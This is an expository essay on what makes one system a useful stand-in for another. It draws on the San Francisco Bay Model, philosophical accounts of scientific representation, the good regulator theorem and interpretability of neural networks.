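# What makes a model a useful stand-in for the system it models

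## Learning about one system by studying another

Scientists and engineers often study one system to learn about another. A naval architect tows a small hull through a tank before anyone builds the ship, a pharmacologist gives a new drug to mice, and a climate scientist runs a simulation. The system they want to learn about is the *target*, or the original, and the one they study in its place is the *stand-in*. Many papers call the stand-in a "model" or "surrogate", but AI researchers also use "model" for the systems they train, so "network" is a less ambiguous word for those.

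Some people think a stand-in is worth studying only if it contains a process that someone can run, alter and probe. On this view, a finding from the stand-in is only a hypothesis about the original until someone tests it on the original. Others think it is enough for the stand-in to closely resemble the original or to have a good record of prediction.

### The San Francisco Bay Model

In the middle of the twentieth century, Californians argued for about thirty years over a plan to dam San Francisco Bay. *John Reber*, by the historian Charles Wollenberg (2014), describes the plan's author, a theatrical producer with no engineering training. Reber wanted two earth dams, one just south of the Bay Bridge and one near the site of today's Richmond–San Rafael Bridge. They would carry roads and railways and hold river water in two freshwater lakes. Only about 15 percent of the bay would have stayed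 tidal. In 1950 Congress gave the Army Corps of Engineers $2.5 million to study the idea. The Corps could not test the dams on the bay itself, so it built a scale model of the bay and tested them there.

The geographer John Elrick dates the model's construction to 1956 and 1957, in a former shipyard warehouse in Sausalito. The Corps surveyed the bay and reproduced its bed in concrete slabs, then added the river delta in the late 1960s. Published sizes for the whole model range from one acre to two, and two calculations support the lower figure. Day (2003), in *Army Corps of Engineers San Francisco Bay Model*, counts 286 slabs, each 12 feet square, which total just under an acre. Pacific Standard's *The Fitness of Physical Models* puts the area reproduced at 1,600 square miles, and dividing both length and breadth by a thousand gives just over an acre. The larger figures presumably include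 the floor around the slabs.

The model's horizontal scale is 1:1000 but its vertical scale is 1:100, so it is ten times too deep for its width. The depth is exaggerated because the bay is very shallow. Two-thirds of the bay and delta is less than 18 feet deep, according to a visitor's account, Back 40 Feet's *ecology of san francisco bay pt 3* (2008). If the vertical scale were also 1:1000, 18 feet of water would be about a fifth of an inch deep, and a tide of about four feet would raise it by a twentieth of an inch. Nobody could measure that reliably, and surface tension and viscosity would keep such a thin film of water from flowing the way a bay does. At 1:100, the same shallows are a little over two inches deep and the tide is about half an inch.

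The two scales determine how fast the model's tide must run. A tide is a very long wave, and its speed is proportional to the square root of the water's depth. At a hundredth of the depth, the wave moves at a tenth of the speed. It travels a thousandth of the distance, so it arrives in a hundredth of the time. A full tidal day of 24 hours and 50 minutes therefore takes 14.9 minutes, as Elrick says. Back 40 Feet gives 14.4 minutes, which is a 24-hour day divided by a hundred. Engineers could run a month of tides in 7.2 hours.

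Exaggerating the depth made the water move too freely. The bed of a channel drags on the water above it, and the total effect grows with the distance the water travels and shrinks with its depth. The ratio of distance to depth is ten times smaller in the warehouse than in the bay, so by the simplest estimate the model's bed needs a drag coefficient about ten times the real one. Bare concrete has far too little drag, so the Corps made up the difference with copper strips that stand up from the slabs and obstruct the flow. According to Day's report, the exaggerated depth *added* friction, but that can't be right, because the water would then have been too slow already and the strips would have slowed it further.

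Nobody could calculate from the shape of the bay how many strips the model needed or where to put them. Engineers measured the tides and currents in the real bay, compared them with the model's, and adjusted the strips until the two matched. Elrick stresses that they had to do this before the Corps could use the model to forecast anything. At first, running the model took seventy technicians.

The Corps put copper strips on the floor of its concrete model, which the real San Francisco Bay doesn't have, to make the model's water behave more like the bay's. Other departures from the original don't affect how the water behaves. Pacific Standard mentions that the builders turned the delta by 45 degrees to fit it into the building, and this made no difference because water follows its channel whichever way the channel points.

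Wollenberg writes that researchers began running the Reber Plan on the model in 1960. Omnia, a University of Pennsylvania magazine, reports that with the barriers in place the water stagnated and the freshwater lakes didn't form. Day reports that the plan would not have saved the 2.4 million acre-feet of fresh water its backers claimed, and the Water Education Foundation's *San Francisco Bay Model* also reports major flooding. These short accounts were written decades later and differ on what went wrong, but they agree that the plan would not have worked. The Corps' 1963 report judged it "infeasible by any frame of reference".

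The model probably gets too much credit for the plan's failure. John Savage, an engineer hired by a state assembly committee, concluded in 1951 that there was too little water to keep the lakes full in summer and too much in winter to keep the delta from flooding. Wollenberg thinks the plan never recovered from Savage's study and the other state studies. The model runs in Sausalito later gave people a second, independent reason to believe Savage's conclusion.

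### A map of the same water

A good nautical chart of the bay is in some ways a better *likeness* than the concrete model, where a likeness is something that shares features with its target, whether or not anyone can make it do anything. The chart shows the delta pointing the right way and has none of the model's added copper. A planner can use it to measure how long each dam would be and how much shoreline would end up behind it, and she can work out the volume of the lakes from the marked depths. These are real discoveries about the bay, which she can make by studying the chart alone.

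But if she draws a line across the chart where the dam would go, nothing else on the chart changes. To find out how the dam would affect the tide, she also needs something like the equations of fluid flow and a computer to solve them. That combination is a good stand-in, and it replaced the Bay Model for research around 2000. The chart supplies the shape of the bay, and the solver calculates the flow that the water produced in the Sausalito model.

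Reber also had a model, which he showed at the 1940 world's fair on Treasure Island. It brought his scheme more attention than ever before. Wollenberg doesn't mention anyone using it to learn whether the lakes would fill.

### Observer, stand-in and target

In his 1965 paper *Matter, Mind and Models*, the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky defined a stand-in as a model of a target, for a given observer, to the extent that the observer can use it to answer his questions about the target. Minsky called this relation "inherently ternary", meaning that it always involves a stand-in, a target and an observer. He warned that leaving out the observer leads to circular arguments about which features of the target are "essential".

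Minsky added that the observer needs a code for putting questions into the model and reading answers out. For the Bay Model, the code is a set of conversion factors: 1,000 for horizontal distance, 100 for height and time, and 10 for speed. A half-inch rise on the gauge means a tidal rise of about four feet, and a float drifting at six inches a second means a current of five feet a second. An engineer who used one factor for every quantity would get wrong results even if the model were working perfectly.

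The definition also makes a model's quality depend on the question being asked. The philosopher Michael Weisberg, who uses the Bay Model as an example in his book *Simulation and Similarity*, told Omnia that he doesn't think "How good is this model?" has an answer until you know what someone wants to do with it. The Corps cared much more about the water's velocity than its temperature. Day's tour guide said that researchers had used the model to track oil spills, but that it cannot account for wind. It is therefore a good stand-in only for the part of a slick's movement that depends on the tide.

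An observer can't make something a useful model just by declaring it one, though. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Representation* (2016) discusses Craig Callender and Jonathan Cohen's proposal that a salt shaker can represent Madagascar if the people at the table agree that it does. Perhaps it can, but critics reply that nobody will learn anything about Madagascar by studying the shaker, and scientists want models they can learn from.

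The general name for this kind of learning is *surrogative reasoning*, a term from the philosopher Chris Swoyer (1991). It covers any case in which someone reasons about a representation and comes away with claims about the thing it represents. The encyclopedia makes it a test for theories of scientific representation: a theory that can't explain how such reasoning works has failed. But it also notes that weather maps and speed-camera photographs allow surrogative reasoning. The term therefore covers the chart as well as the concrete, and anyone who thinks a useful stand-in has to *run* needs a further argument. (How much of the work plain similarity can do is a question with a large literature of its own.)

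Nguyen and Frigg's *Scientific Representation* (2022) explains the steps using a ship. The shipbuilder makes a small hull of the right shape, moves it through a tank and measures the resistance. The next step, which is easy to forget, is to translate facts about the small hull into claims about a liner at sea. This requires fluid mechanics, because simply multiplying the measured resistance by the scale doesn't work.

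Their other example has no physical model in it at all. A stunt planner wants to know how fast a car must go to jump a half-open drawbridge, so she imagines a sphere leaving a ramp in a vacuum. If the bridge has length *l* and its leaves stand at an angle α, the gap between them is *l*(1 − cos α), and the least speed that clears it is

v = √( g · l · (1 − cos α) / sin 2α )

where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity. She can put in an angle that nobody has ever tried and get a speed out. What she gets is the speed for a sphere in a vacuum, and whether an Aston Martin would make it is still an open question.

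These ideas predate 1965. In *The Nature of Explanation* (1943), the psychologist Kenneth Craik argued that thinking consists of running a small-scale model of the world inside the head. He held that a model had to work like its target in the respects that mattered but didn't have to look like it. One of his examples was Lord Kelvin's tide predictor, a machine of pulleys that adds up oscillations to give the height of the tide at a port. Two years later, in *The Role of Models in Science*, the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth and the mathematician Norbert Wiener distinguished material models from formal ones. They joked that the best material model of a cat is another cat, preferably the same one, though a model that left nothing out would be no easier to study than the original.

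### Some terms, with the bay as the example

A *generative process* is one whose parts, when run, produce behaviour, including behaviour under conditions nobody has yet observed. The water moving over the slabs in Sausalito is an example. When engineers ran the model, stagnant water appeared behind the dams, though none of them had built it in. Kelvin's machine is harder to classify. It runs and predicts next year's tides very well, but its settings come from past tide records at one port, and it has no pulley to represent a dam.

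"Generative" has two other common meanings. In statistics, a generative model describes how probable each possible set of data is, so one can draw new samples from it. (A discriminative model only estimates one thing given another, such as the chance of a flood given the rainfall.) A generative model fitted to a century of tide tables could produce convincing new tables even if no part of it corresponded to a channel one could block. In everyday use, "generative AI" means systems that produce text, pictures or sound. A chatbot is generative in both senses. It is also a generative process for its own text, but that alone doesn't make it a good stand-in for anything else, such as a human writer.

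A *mechanism* consists of parts, their activities and their arrangement, which together produce a behaviour, though philosophers dispute the details of this definition. In San Francisco Bay, the parts include the basins and the narrow strait at the Golden Gate, the activities include water flowing and friction with the bed slowing it, and the arrangement is which basin opens into which.

An *intervention* sets some part of a system to a chosen value from outside, to see what changes. Putting a barrier across the concrete bay is an intervention, and so is increasing the flow of the rivers. An *ablation* is an intervention that removes a part or replaces its output with an uninformative value. Pulling out all the copper strips in one channel to see what they had been doing would be an ablation.

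*Hypothesis transfer* means taking a finding about the stand-in as a conjecture about the target, to be tested there. The claim that a dam near Richmond will leave stagnant water behind it is such a conjecture, but it was never tested because nobody built the dam. The Corps had checked its model against the tides of an open bay. A dam changes the currents, and strips that give the right drag at the old speeds may give the wrong drag at new ones. Savage's separate study offers some reassurance, surely enough to justify leaving the bay alone, but it isn't a measurement of a dammed bay.

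### What a neural network is

Much of the recent work on stand-ins concerns neural networks, the kind of program behind chatbots and image recognition. Researchers build simpler stand-ins to explain networks, study one network to learn about another, and use networks as stand-ins for brains.

A neural network is a long calculation with many adjustable numbers, called *weights*. The calculation runs in stages, or *layers*. In the simplest design, each unit in a layer multiplies each number from the previous layer by a weight, adds up the results and applies a simple rule, such as replacing a negative total with zero. The resulting numbers are the *activations*. After training, the weights stay fixed, while the activations change with each input.

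A network that handles language first cuts the text into pieces, usually words or parts of words, and turns each piece into a list of numbers. Most such networks contain *attention heads*. At each position in the text, a head assigns a weight to each earlier position and copies information from those positions in proportion to the weights. After the last layer, the network has an *output score* for every piece in its vocabulary, and a standard formula turns the scores into probabilities. Given "the Golden Gate Bridge is in San", a competent network gives "Francisco" a very high score.

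Engineers choose a network's number of layers and heads and collect the text, but training sets the weights. A program runs the network on a passage, compares its scores with the word that actually came next, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have improved the result. It repeats this an enormous number of times. The engineers in Sausalito similarly adjusted copper strips until the tides were right, but they knew what a strip was for. A researcher can read every weight in a trained network, overwrite any activation in the middle of a run, and run it again as often as she likes. That is far more access than anyone has to a bay or a brain, though she may still have no idea what a particular head does.

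Work with a stand-in follows the same stages whatever the target. Researchers judge whether the stand-in is enough like the target, and in which respects. They build or find a mechanism that produces the behaviour, run it, and remove or change parts to see which ones matter. They then treat the result as a hypothesis about the target and, if possible, test it there.

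## How far likeness makes something a useful model

A shipbuilder can learn about a liner from a small hull, and the obvious explanation is that the two are alike. If they share the properties that matter, what she learns about one probably holds for the other. This idea is at least as old as Plato, and the philosopher Ronald Giere thought it covered words, equations and photographs as well as scientific models. Other philosophers have been attacking it for half a century, but most of their objections concern what makes one thing a model *of* another, not what makes it useful to learn from.

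### Why resemblance is not enough

Nelson Goodman's best-known objection starts from the idea that two things are similar if they share some property. A salt shaker and Madagascar both weigh more than a gram, and both are closer to the sun than Neptune is. Any two objects share properties like these, so everything is similar to everything else. If similarity were enough for representation, everything would represent everything. The natural reply is that only relevant and close enough similarities count, but then somebody has to decide what is relevant, because the resemblance itself doesn't determine that.

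Goodman also pointed out that similarity runs in both directions, while representation usually doesn't. A photograph of a cracked aeroplane wing resembles the wing as much as the wing resembles the photograph, but an engineer can use the photograph to represent the wing without the wing representing the photograph. Everything also resembles itself perfectly, yet few things represent themselves. Counting only similarities in relevant respects doesn't solve either problem, because a model hull and a liner resemble each other in shape, and each also resembles itself in shape.

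Hilary Putnam imagined an ant that crawls across a patch of sand and happens to leave a line that looks like Winston Churchill. The ant has never seen Churchill and did not intend to draw him. Putnam concluded that the line isn't a picture of Churchill, although a passer-by might treat it as one. So even a close resemblance in the right respects isn't enough to make one thing represent another.

Mauricio Suárez repeated the objection about symmetry in 2003 and also argued that a similarity theory can't account for models that are wrong. If a model represents its target only when the two are similar in the relevant respects, then a model that gets those respects wrong isn't a model of the target at all, not even a bad one. Nguyen and Frigg give the example of a shipbuilder who has no plans of a ship and uses an empty barrel as her model. The barrel is a terrible model of the ship, but it is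 still a model of the ship. They also imagine that the planner of the drawbridge stunt has mismeasured the angle of the bridge, which is really twice as large. If she put 20 degrees into her formula and the bridge stands at 40, the car needs about 1.6 times the speed she calculated, and it will end up in the Thames because her model of the bridge was wrong.

Suárez also denied that a model must resemble what it represents. Physicists once built models of the ether, but those models couldn't resemble it because the ether doesn't exist. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also describes the Phillips–Newlyn machine, which uses water flowing through pipes and tanks to represent money moving through an economy, even though the machine looks nothing like an economy.

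Some philosophers have replaced resemblance with shared mathematical structure. Two systems are *isomorphic* if their parts can be paired off so that the relations among the parts of one match the relations among the parts of the other. This is much harder to satisfy than similarity, but it is also symmetric, and the same structure turns up in unrelated systems. A pendulum making small swings obeys the same equation as an electric circuit with a capacitor and a coil, and that alone doesn't make the circuit a model of the pendulum. Still, because the two share this structure, an engineer could learn about the pendulum by building the circuit and measuring the charge in place of the displacement.

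### Respects and purposes

Giere's answer was that a person uses a model to represent part of the world for some purpose, and specifies in which respects, and how closely, she takes the two to be similar. He called such a claim a *theoretical hypothesis*. The shipbuilder's hypothesis might be that the model hull's resistance, after the usual corrections, matches the liner's to within five per cent, which is close enough for choosing an engine.

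This deals with most of the objections, though the ether remains a problem. She uses the hull to make a claim about the liner and not the reverse, so it no longer matters that similarity is symmetric. Nobody has used the ant's line to make a claim. And because a hypothesis can be false, a barrel can be a bad model of a ship.

Critics reply that the user alone now makes the hull a representation, and similarity only determines whether that representation is accurate. Giere more or less admitted this when he called similarity "the most important way, but probably not the only way" for models to represent. This concedes little to someone who wants a useful model, because the shipbuilder already knows which ship her hull stands for and needs to know whether her hypothesis about it is true.

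### Weisberg's score

Michael Weisberg tried to make "similar in the relevant respects" precise. He started from the work of the psychologist Amos Tversky, who analyzed similarity by comparing lists of features. Roger Shepard's older approach places objects in a space and measures the distance between them, but it requires a numerical value for every feature that matters. Tversky's lists only require saying whether each object has a given feature.

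Weisberg divides the features into attributes, which are properties and patterns of behaviour, and mechanisms, which bring those about. His formula for the similarity of a model *m* to a target *t* is

S(m, t) = [θ f(Mₐ ∩ Tₐ) + ρ f(Mₘ ∩ Tₘ)] / [θ f(Mₐ ∩ Tₐ) + ρ f(Mₘ ∩ Tₘ) + α f(Mₐ − Tₐ) + β f(Mₘ − Tₘ) + γ f(Tₐ − Mₐ) + δ f(Tₘ − Mₘ)]

*M* and *T* are the features of the model and the target, and the subscripts a and m stand for attributes and mechanisms. The sign ∩ marks the features that both have, and the minus sign marks those found only in the one written before it. The function *f* gives a set of features a weight, which in the simplest case is the number of features in the set. The Greek letters determine how much each group counts. The score is the weight of the shared features divided by the total weight of the shared and unshared features, so it runs from 0 to 1.

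Suppose a target has 10 attributes and 4 mechanisms. A static likeness shares 8 of the attributes and none of the mechanisms, while a crude simulation shares 3 of each. Neither has features the target lacks.

| What counts | Likeness | Crude simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Everything, equally | 8/14 = 0.57 | 6/14 = 0.43 |
| Attributes only | 8/10 = 0.80 | 3/10 = 0.30 |
| Mechanisms only | 0/4 = 0 | 3/4 = 0.75 |

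The choice between the likeness and the simulation depends on how much a mechanism counts relative to an attribute. If each mechanism counts as much as *w* attributes, the likeness has a shared weight of 8 and the simulation has 3 + 3*w*, with the same denominator for both. The likeness scores higher if everything counts equally (*w* = 1), and the two tie when *w* is 5/3. Above that value, the simulation scores higher, so someone who thinks a mechanism is worth two attributes, or that only mechanisms count, should choose it.

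The weights almost entirely determine the result in this example. Weisberg thinks a scientist should choose them according to what she is trying to find out, but the formula itself doesn't determine how much a mechanism should matter to her. The facts still constrain the result. If a second simulation shared the same 3 attributes and only 2 of the same mechanisms, no choice of weights would rank it above the first. The choice of weights determines which stand-in ranks higher only when each has something the other lacks. Even after choosing the weights, a scientist can be wrong about which features her stand-in shares with the target.

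A worse difficulty is that the score depends on how someone divides up the features. The shape of a shoreline could count as one attribute, or as one for every bay and headland. If she splits one of the likeness's 8 shared attributes into ten, its equal-weights score rises from 8/14 to 17/23, or 0.74. If the simulation doesn't share that attribute, its score falls to 6/23, or 0.26. Nothing about the target or either stand-in has changed. Researchers who score networks on their similarity to brains have to make the same kind of choice about what to count.

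The formula can make similarity one-directional if the user wants that. Suppose she penalises a model for having features its target lacks but not for leaving features out. The crude simulation then scores 6/6 as a model of the target, while the target scores only 6/14 as a model of the simulation, because it has 8 features the simulation lacks. Everything still gets a perfect score as a model of itself, so the formula answers only half of Goodman's logical objection.

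Other critics have asked what it means to share a feature. A red telephone box and a red London bus are alike in colour even if the reds differ slightly, but a strict list of shared features would leave out their colour. Similarly, models and their targets often have values that are close but not equal. Donal Khosrowi has suggested that "sharing" should sometimes mean having the same feature and sometimes having a sufficiently close one. That seems right, though the user must then also decide which meaning applies.

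In the formula, any departure from the target also either lowers a model's score or leaves it unchanged. The copper strips in the San Francisco Bay Model made it a better model, but they lower its score unless their weight in the formula is zero. Someone could instead describe the shared feature as "the right amount of drag", but only if she already knew what the strips were for.

### Does a thermostat contain a model?

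On the forum LessWrong, Richard Kennaway argued that a device can keep something at a desired value without containing any model of it. A simple cruise control, for instance, works by the rule

output = constant × (desired speed − measured speed)

Nothing in the device stands for the slope of the road, the wind or the weight of the passengers. It doesn't predict anything, and if the hill is too steep for the device to work, it keeps applying the same rule. Its designer had to know how engines respond to the accelerator, and so had a model, but didn't put it in the car. Kennaway thought the same was true of a thermostat. He used "model" to mean something inside a device whose parts relate to one another as the matching properties of the outside world do.

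Another member, SilasBarta, replied that a controller has a model of its environment if there is *mutual information* between them. Mutual information measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. If a room is equally likely to be too cold or warm enough, and the heating is on exactly when the room is too cold, then you can tell which it is by looking at the switch, so the mutual information is one bit. SilasBarta pointed out that everyone agrees a computer simulation of an aircraft is a model, though it too is just hardware with its switches set in a certain way until somebody reads it. He also thought that requiring an isomorphism would rule out every imperfect model.

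Kennaway answered that mutual information already had a perfectly good name. Engineers who write about "model-based control" use "model" more narrowly, to mean a part of the controller that they have built to respond to inputs as the real process does. A thermostat has no such part, but some factory controllers do, because the process reacts too slowly for them to wait for the result.

One of Kennaway's exercises also counts against the mutual-information test. A thermostat turns the heating on at 20 degrees and off at 21. Someone puts a candle near it, which keeps it five degrees warmer than the rest of the room. The thermostat stays between 20 and 21, and the room settles between 15 and 16. The reading carries as much information about the room as before, because the room is always five degrees cooler. By SilasBarta's test, the thermostat still models the room as well as ever, though the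 room is now too cold. This is the problem Suárez found with similarity. A reading can be wrong only if someone has decided what it is supposed to mean.

Much of the argument was about how to use the word "model", but Kennaway's narrower sense is more helpful for anyone choosing a stand-in. A thermostat can show the current temperature, but nobody could learn from studying it what would happen if they opened a window.

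### The good regulator theorem

A well-known theorem appears to prove Kennaway wrong. Conant and Ashby's *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model* (1970) claimed that anyone who wants to control a system has to model it, and that the brain must therefore model its surroundings. The paper has more than 1,700 citations, according to Alfred Harwood's *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem* (2024), which also mentions a debate about whether the original paper shows what its title claims.

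The proof concerns a system whose states *S* occur with fixed probabilities, a regulator that takes an action *R* in response to each state, and an outcome *Z* that depends on both. Conant and Ashby count the regulator as successful if it makes the *entropy* of the outcomes as low as possible:

H(Z) = − Σ p(z) log p(z)

The entropy is zero if the same outcome always occurs, and it rises as the outcomes become more varied.

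In any given state of the system, all the actions that the best possible regulator might take must lead to the same outcome. If two of them led to different outcomes, its designer could make the outcomes less varied by shifting some probability towards whichever of the two is more common overall (or towards either, if they are equally common). With two outcomes, for example, moving from probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 to 0.8 and 0.2 reduces the entropy from 0.88 bits to 0.72. The best possible regulator can't be improved in this way. Since its possible actions in each state all lead to the same outcome, it can always take the same one without doing any worse. The *simplest* of the best regulators therefore acts as a fixed function of the system's state.

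Conant and Ashby acknowledged that their theorem doesn't rule out other regulators that may do just as well without being models in this sense, and called these "unnecessarily complex". Their sense of "model" is also very weak. If someone tapes a cellar's light switch off, the cellar stays dark whatever the weather. The outcome never varies, so its entropy is zero and no regulator could do better. The switch's position is the same in all weather, which makes it a fixed function of the weather and therefore, by the theorem's standard, a model of it.

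Conant and Ashby knew that defining "model" was a problem. They described a series from a table-top replica of Chartres cathedral, through a model of Switzerland with exaggerated mountains, to a subway map on which only the connections are right. They couldn't find a natural boundary at which models stop. They even remarked that adjusting the definitions might seem to make almost any assertion true, including their own title.

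In *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, John Wentworth (2021) called the original paper's title and summary perhaps the most misleading he had ever seen on a mathematical paper. One of his complaints is that the proof assumes the regulator receives the system's exact state as input, so a device that simply repeated its input would count as a model. Even if the regulator has to work out the state from other data, the argument shows only that it behaves *as if* it first reconstructed the state and then acted on it, not that it does so internally.

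In Wentworth's repair, the regulator needs to store information. Suppose a pilot can study a harbour chart tonight but must leave it at home tomorrow, when someone will ask her a question about the harbour. If she knows the question will be about the depth at one pier, she can write a single number on her hand. If it could be about anything on the chart, her notes have to preserve all the chart's information about the harbour.

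In the general version, the regulator receives some data *X*, keeps a summary *M*, and then receives further data *Y* before it acts. Wentworth assumes that the regulator makes the best possible decisions and that *M* contains no more information than those decisions require. He also assumes that *Y* can vary enough that, whenever two values of *X* justify different beliefs about the system, the best action differs for some *Y*. *M* must then differ between those two values of *X*, or the regulator would act the same way in both cases and be wrong in one. If two values of *X* justify the same beliefs, *M* must be the same for both, or it would contain more information than needed. *M* therefore corresponds exactly to the probabilities that someone should give to the system's possible states after seeing *X*.

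Wentworth replaced low entropy with expected utility, the average value of the outcomes. He wasn't sure that the imperfect-knowledge result would hold for entropy, but *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* offers a proof that it does.

The repaired theorem is a much better argument that some controllers must contain models. It doesn't apply to a thermostat, which faces the same problem every time and acts on its current reading. It also doesn't show that the model has to run. The pilot's task requires only a likeness of the harbour, which her notes provide. If she might be asked what a dam would do, her notes need to cover that too, but a long enough table of answers would still be sufficient.

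Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) partly support both sides of the thermostat dispute in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*. They first choose a set of good conditions, such as a room between 19 and 25 degrees. They call a regulator good if conditions stay in that set forever from some set of joint starting points for the device and its surroundings. They prove that an observer can always interpret such a regulator as having beliefs about its surroundings, which change consistently as it receives new input. The beliefs may be trivial, for example that the surroundings could be in any state compatible with successful regulation. Every good regulator therefore has a model in this sense, but a different observer could attribute different beliefs to the same device. Virgo and colleagues describe the model as part of a stance the observer takes, although real patterns in the device's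 behaviour limit which interpretations work.

### Models that need no likeness

If an observer's interpretation is so important, perhaps a model doesn't need to resemble its target. *Inferentialists* think a model matters because of the conclusions people can draw from it. Suárez, who defends a minimal version, gives two conditions for a model to represent a target. The model's "representational force" must point to the target, and the model must allow someone to draw inferences about the target. These inferences can be false, which explains how a model can misrepresent its target. Suárez deliberately doesn't explain what makes the inferences possible, and critics such as Gabriele Contessa think this leaves them mysterious.

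Khalifa, Millson and Risjord (2022), in *Scientific Representation*, try to explain it without mentioning similarity. One of their examples is a pair of equations that Alfred Lotka and Vito Volterra proposed independently:

dx/dt = ax − bxy

dy/dt = cxy − ey

These equations have a steady solution at *x* = *e*/*c* and *y* = *a*/*b*, and otherwise *x* and *y* rise and fall in turn. We can infer nothing about animals from them until someone decides that *x* is the number of prey and *y* the number of predators, and measures the rates at which they breed, eat and die. The result must then follow from the equations and answer a question that someone is asking about the animals, and nothing else that scientists know, such as that there is an epidemic among the prey, may undermine it. If all these conditions hold, the inference is justified, and for Khalifa and his co-authors that is what it takes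 for the equations to represent the animals.

Opponents object that this brings representation back in, because deciding that *x* is the number of prey looks very much like deciding what *x* represents. Proponents think they can answer this objection, and the debate continues. Their conditions are useful however it is resolved, because they show how many separate things have to go right before a result about a model gives us reason to believe something about the world.

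Roman Frigg and James Nguyen's DEKI account keeps representation at the centre but drops the requirement of resemblance. It is named after its four conditions: denotation, exemplification, keying-up and imputation. In the Phillips–Newlyn machine, the water and tanks *denote* parts of a particular economy. The machine *exemplifies* certain properties, which means that it has them, under an interpretation, and draws attention to them. The interpretation includes a rule that a litre of water is worth a certain amount of money. A *key* then translates these properties into properties of the economy, and the user *imputes* the results to the economy, which means claiming that the economy has them. On the London Tube map, the key matches colours to lines. For the shipbuilder's hull, the key is fluid mechanics.

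DEKI explains what someone using a model claims about its target, but not why anyone should believe the claim. A user of the machine who got the value of a litre wrong by a factor of ten would still meet all four conditions. Jared Millson and Mark Risjord have criticised the account because it can't separate justified inferences from unjustified ones. Frigg and Nguyen reasonably treat accuracy as a separate question, but it is the question that a person choosing a stand-in most wants to answer.

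Likeness probably matters when a single fixed key repeatedly translates facts about the water into true claims about the economy, including in cases that nobody used to write the key. It would then be very strange if the flow of water and the flow of money had nothing in common. What they share may be abstract and visible only after translation, as with the pendulum and the circuit. Whether "similarity" is a good word for this is still disputed.

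### Trained networks that don't resemble their targets

The same dispute also arises in machine learning. In 2017 Andre Esteva and colleagues trained a network to recognise melanoma, a skin cancer, from photographs, and it reportedly did better than dermatologists. The network receives each photograph shrunk to 299 pixels square, as an array of numbers for red, green and blue. It then detects patterns that may have nothing to do with what causes the disease. Michael Tamir and Elay Shech argued in 2022 that distortions like these can prevent such a network from representing its target.

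Emily Sullivan, in *Do ML models represent their targets?*, replies that they are assuming a similarity theory. She borrows an example from Nguyen. A photograph of Barack Obama with its colours inverted looks much less like him than the original does, but anyone who knows about the inversion can learn exactly the same things from it. She thinks the resized images can likewise represent moles if someone has the right function for translating them back.

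Sullivan compares trained networks with the economist Thomas Schelling's model of segregation. Schelling moved pieces around a checkerboard on the assumption that people want a certain proportion of their neighbours to be like them. The board always became segregated. Real cities are not much like this checkerboard, where moving is free and there is no institutional racism. But in Nguyen's view, the model supports the more modest claim that even weak preferences of this kind make real cities susceptible to segregation. Similarly, a network's classification of one mole might support the claim that certain differences in pigment are possible signs of melanoma. To reach that claim, a researcher first needs a method for finding which features the network relied on, and then a way to translate those features into facts about skin.

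This is a good argument that a network *can* represent something it doesn't resemble, but it is less reassuring about any particular network. The inverted photograph is an easy case, because everybody knows the translation and can reverse it exactly. Shrinking a photograph throws away detail that no function can restore, and Sullivan accepts that we may not know how to translate what happens between a network's input and its output. Suppose that doctors tend to put a ruler beside a mole when they are worried about it, and the network has learned to detect rulers. Its classifications could be right most of the time, and so would be useful to a clinic that took photographs in the same way. But a researcher would be wrong to treat them as evidence about pigment, because they depend on when doctors use rulers.

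### What maps and diagrams can answer

Maps and diagrams are useful without anyone running them. An X-ray can show whether a bone is broken, and a wiring diagram shows which fuse protects which socket. For questions like these, a simulation would usually be slower and less reliable than a good picture.

The questions people can answer with a map depend on which features its maker kept. The Tube map shows the order of the stations and where the lines meet, so passengers can use it to count stops and plan changes. It doesn't preserve distances. Leicester Square and Covent Garden are only a few hundred yards apart, but many visitors take a train between them because the map doesn't show that they could walk.

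A passenger can even use a map to answer some questions about changes. If the Victoria line closes, a passenger at King's Cross can cross it out and see that the Circle line also goes to Victoria. Her answer follows from the connections on the map and a simple rule, that trains still run along the lines she hasn't crossed out. But she can't use the map to work out how crowded the Circle line will be. That depends on how many of the thousands of other people affected by the closure also take the Circle line, rather than taking a bus or going home. To work it out, someone would have to add passengers to the map and give them rules for what to do when a line closes.

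## Building a model whose parts produce the behaviour

Adding passengers and rules for how they travel turns the Tube map into a small generative process. A modeller can then close one line after another and see how crowded the others get. She could instead look up how many people went through the ticket barriers during past closures, which is much less work and sometimes enough. The difference between the two approaches is easier to see in machines simpler than a railway.

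### Two devices that add

Suppose two devices each take three numbers and display their sum. Device A adds the first two numbers, stores the result, and then adds the third. Device B adds the last two, stores the result, and then adds the first. Given 2, 3 and 5, A stores 5 and B stores 8:

A: (2 + 3) + 5 = 10

B: 2 + (3 + 5) = 10

They agree on every other input too, because the grouping makes no difference to a sum. Someone who records only inputs and outputs can't find out which device she has, however long she keeps at it. But suppose she reaches inside and sets the stored value to zero just before the last step. A then displays 5, which is the third number, and B displays 2, which is the first. (Researchers do much the same to a neural network when they ablate part of it.)

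Statisticians call this a problem of *identifiability*, meaning whether the available evidence singles out one explanation or fits several incompatible ones equally well. Sums alone can't identify the device, but adding one intervention is enough if A and B are the only candidates.

A complete table of sums would perfectly predict either device while it was working, but the table has no row for "stored value set to zero". The owner could add one by tampering with the device and recording the result, but she would need more rows for each new kind of damage. If she knew A's steps, she could fill in all these rows without touching A.

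### Looking inside the gearbox

John Wentworth, who repaired the good regulator theorem, makes this point with an imagined gearbox in *Gears vs Behavior* (2019). A crank on one side turns a wheel on the other. Teams compete to predict the wheel's rotation from the crank's, using hundreds of thousands of measurements, and the winning algorithm is extremely accurate. But a box with three gears and a box with five can turn the wheel in exactly the same way, so nobody could use the algorithm to tell which box they had.

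Wentworth calls a model *gears-level* if it could predict all of a system's outward behaviour correctly and still be proved false by looking inside the system. "This device stores the sum of the first two numbers" is a gears-level claim, unlike "This device adds", which describes only outward behaviour.

He gives several reasons to want such a model even if one only cares about the outputs. The simplest is that the internal parts provide data. For example, anyone who can see the gears can count their teeth and work out how the wheel will turn without measuring the wheel.

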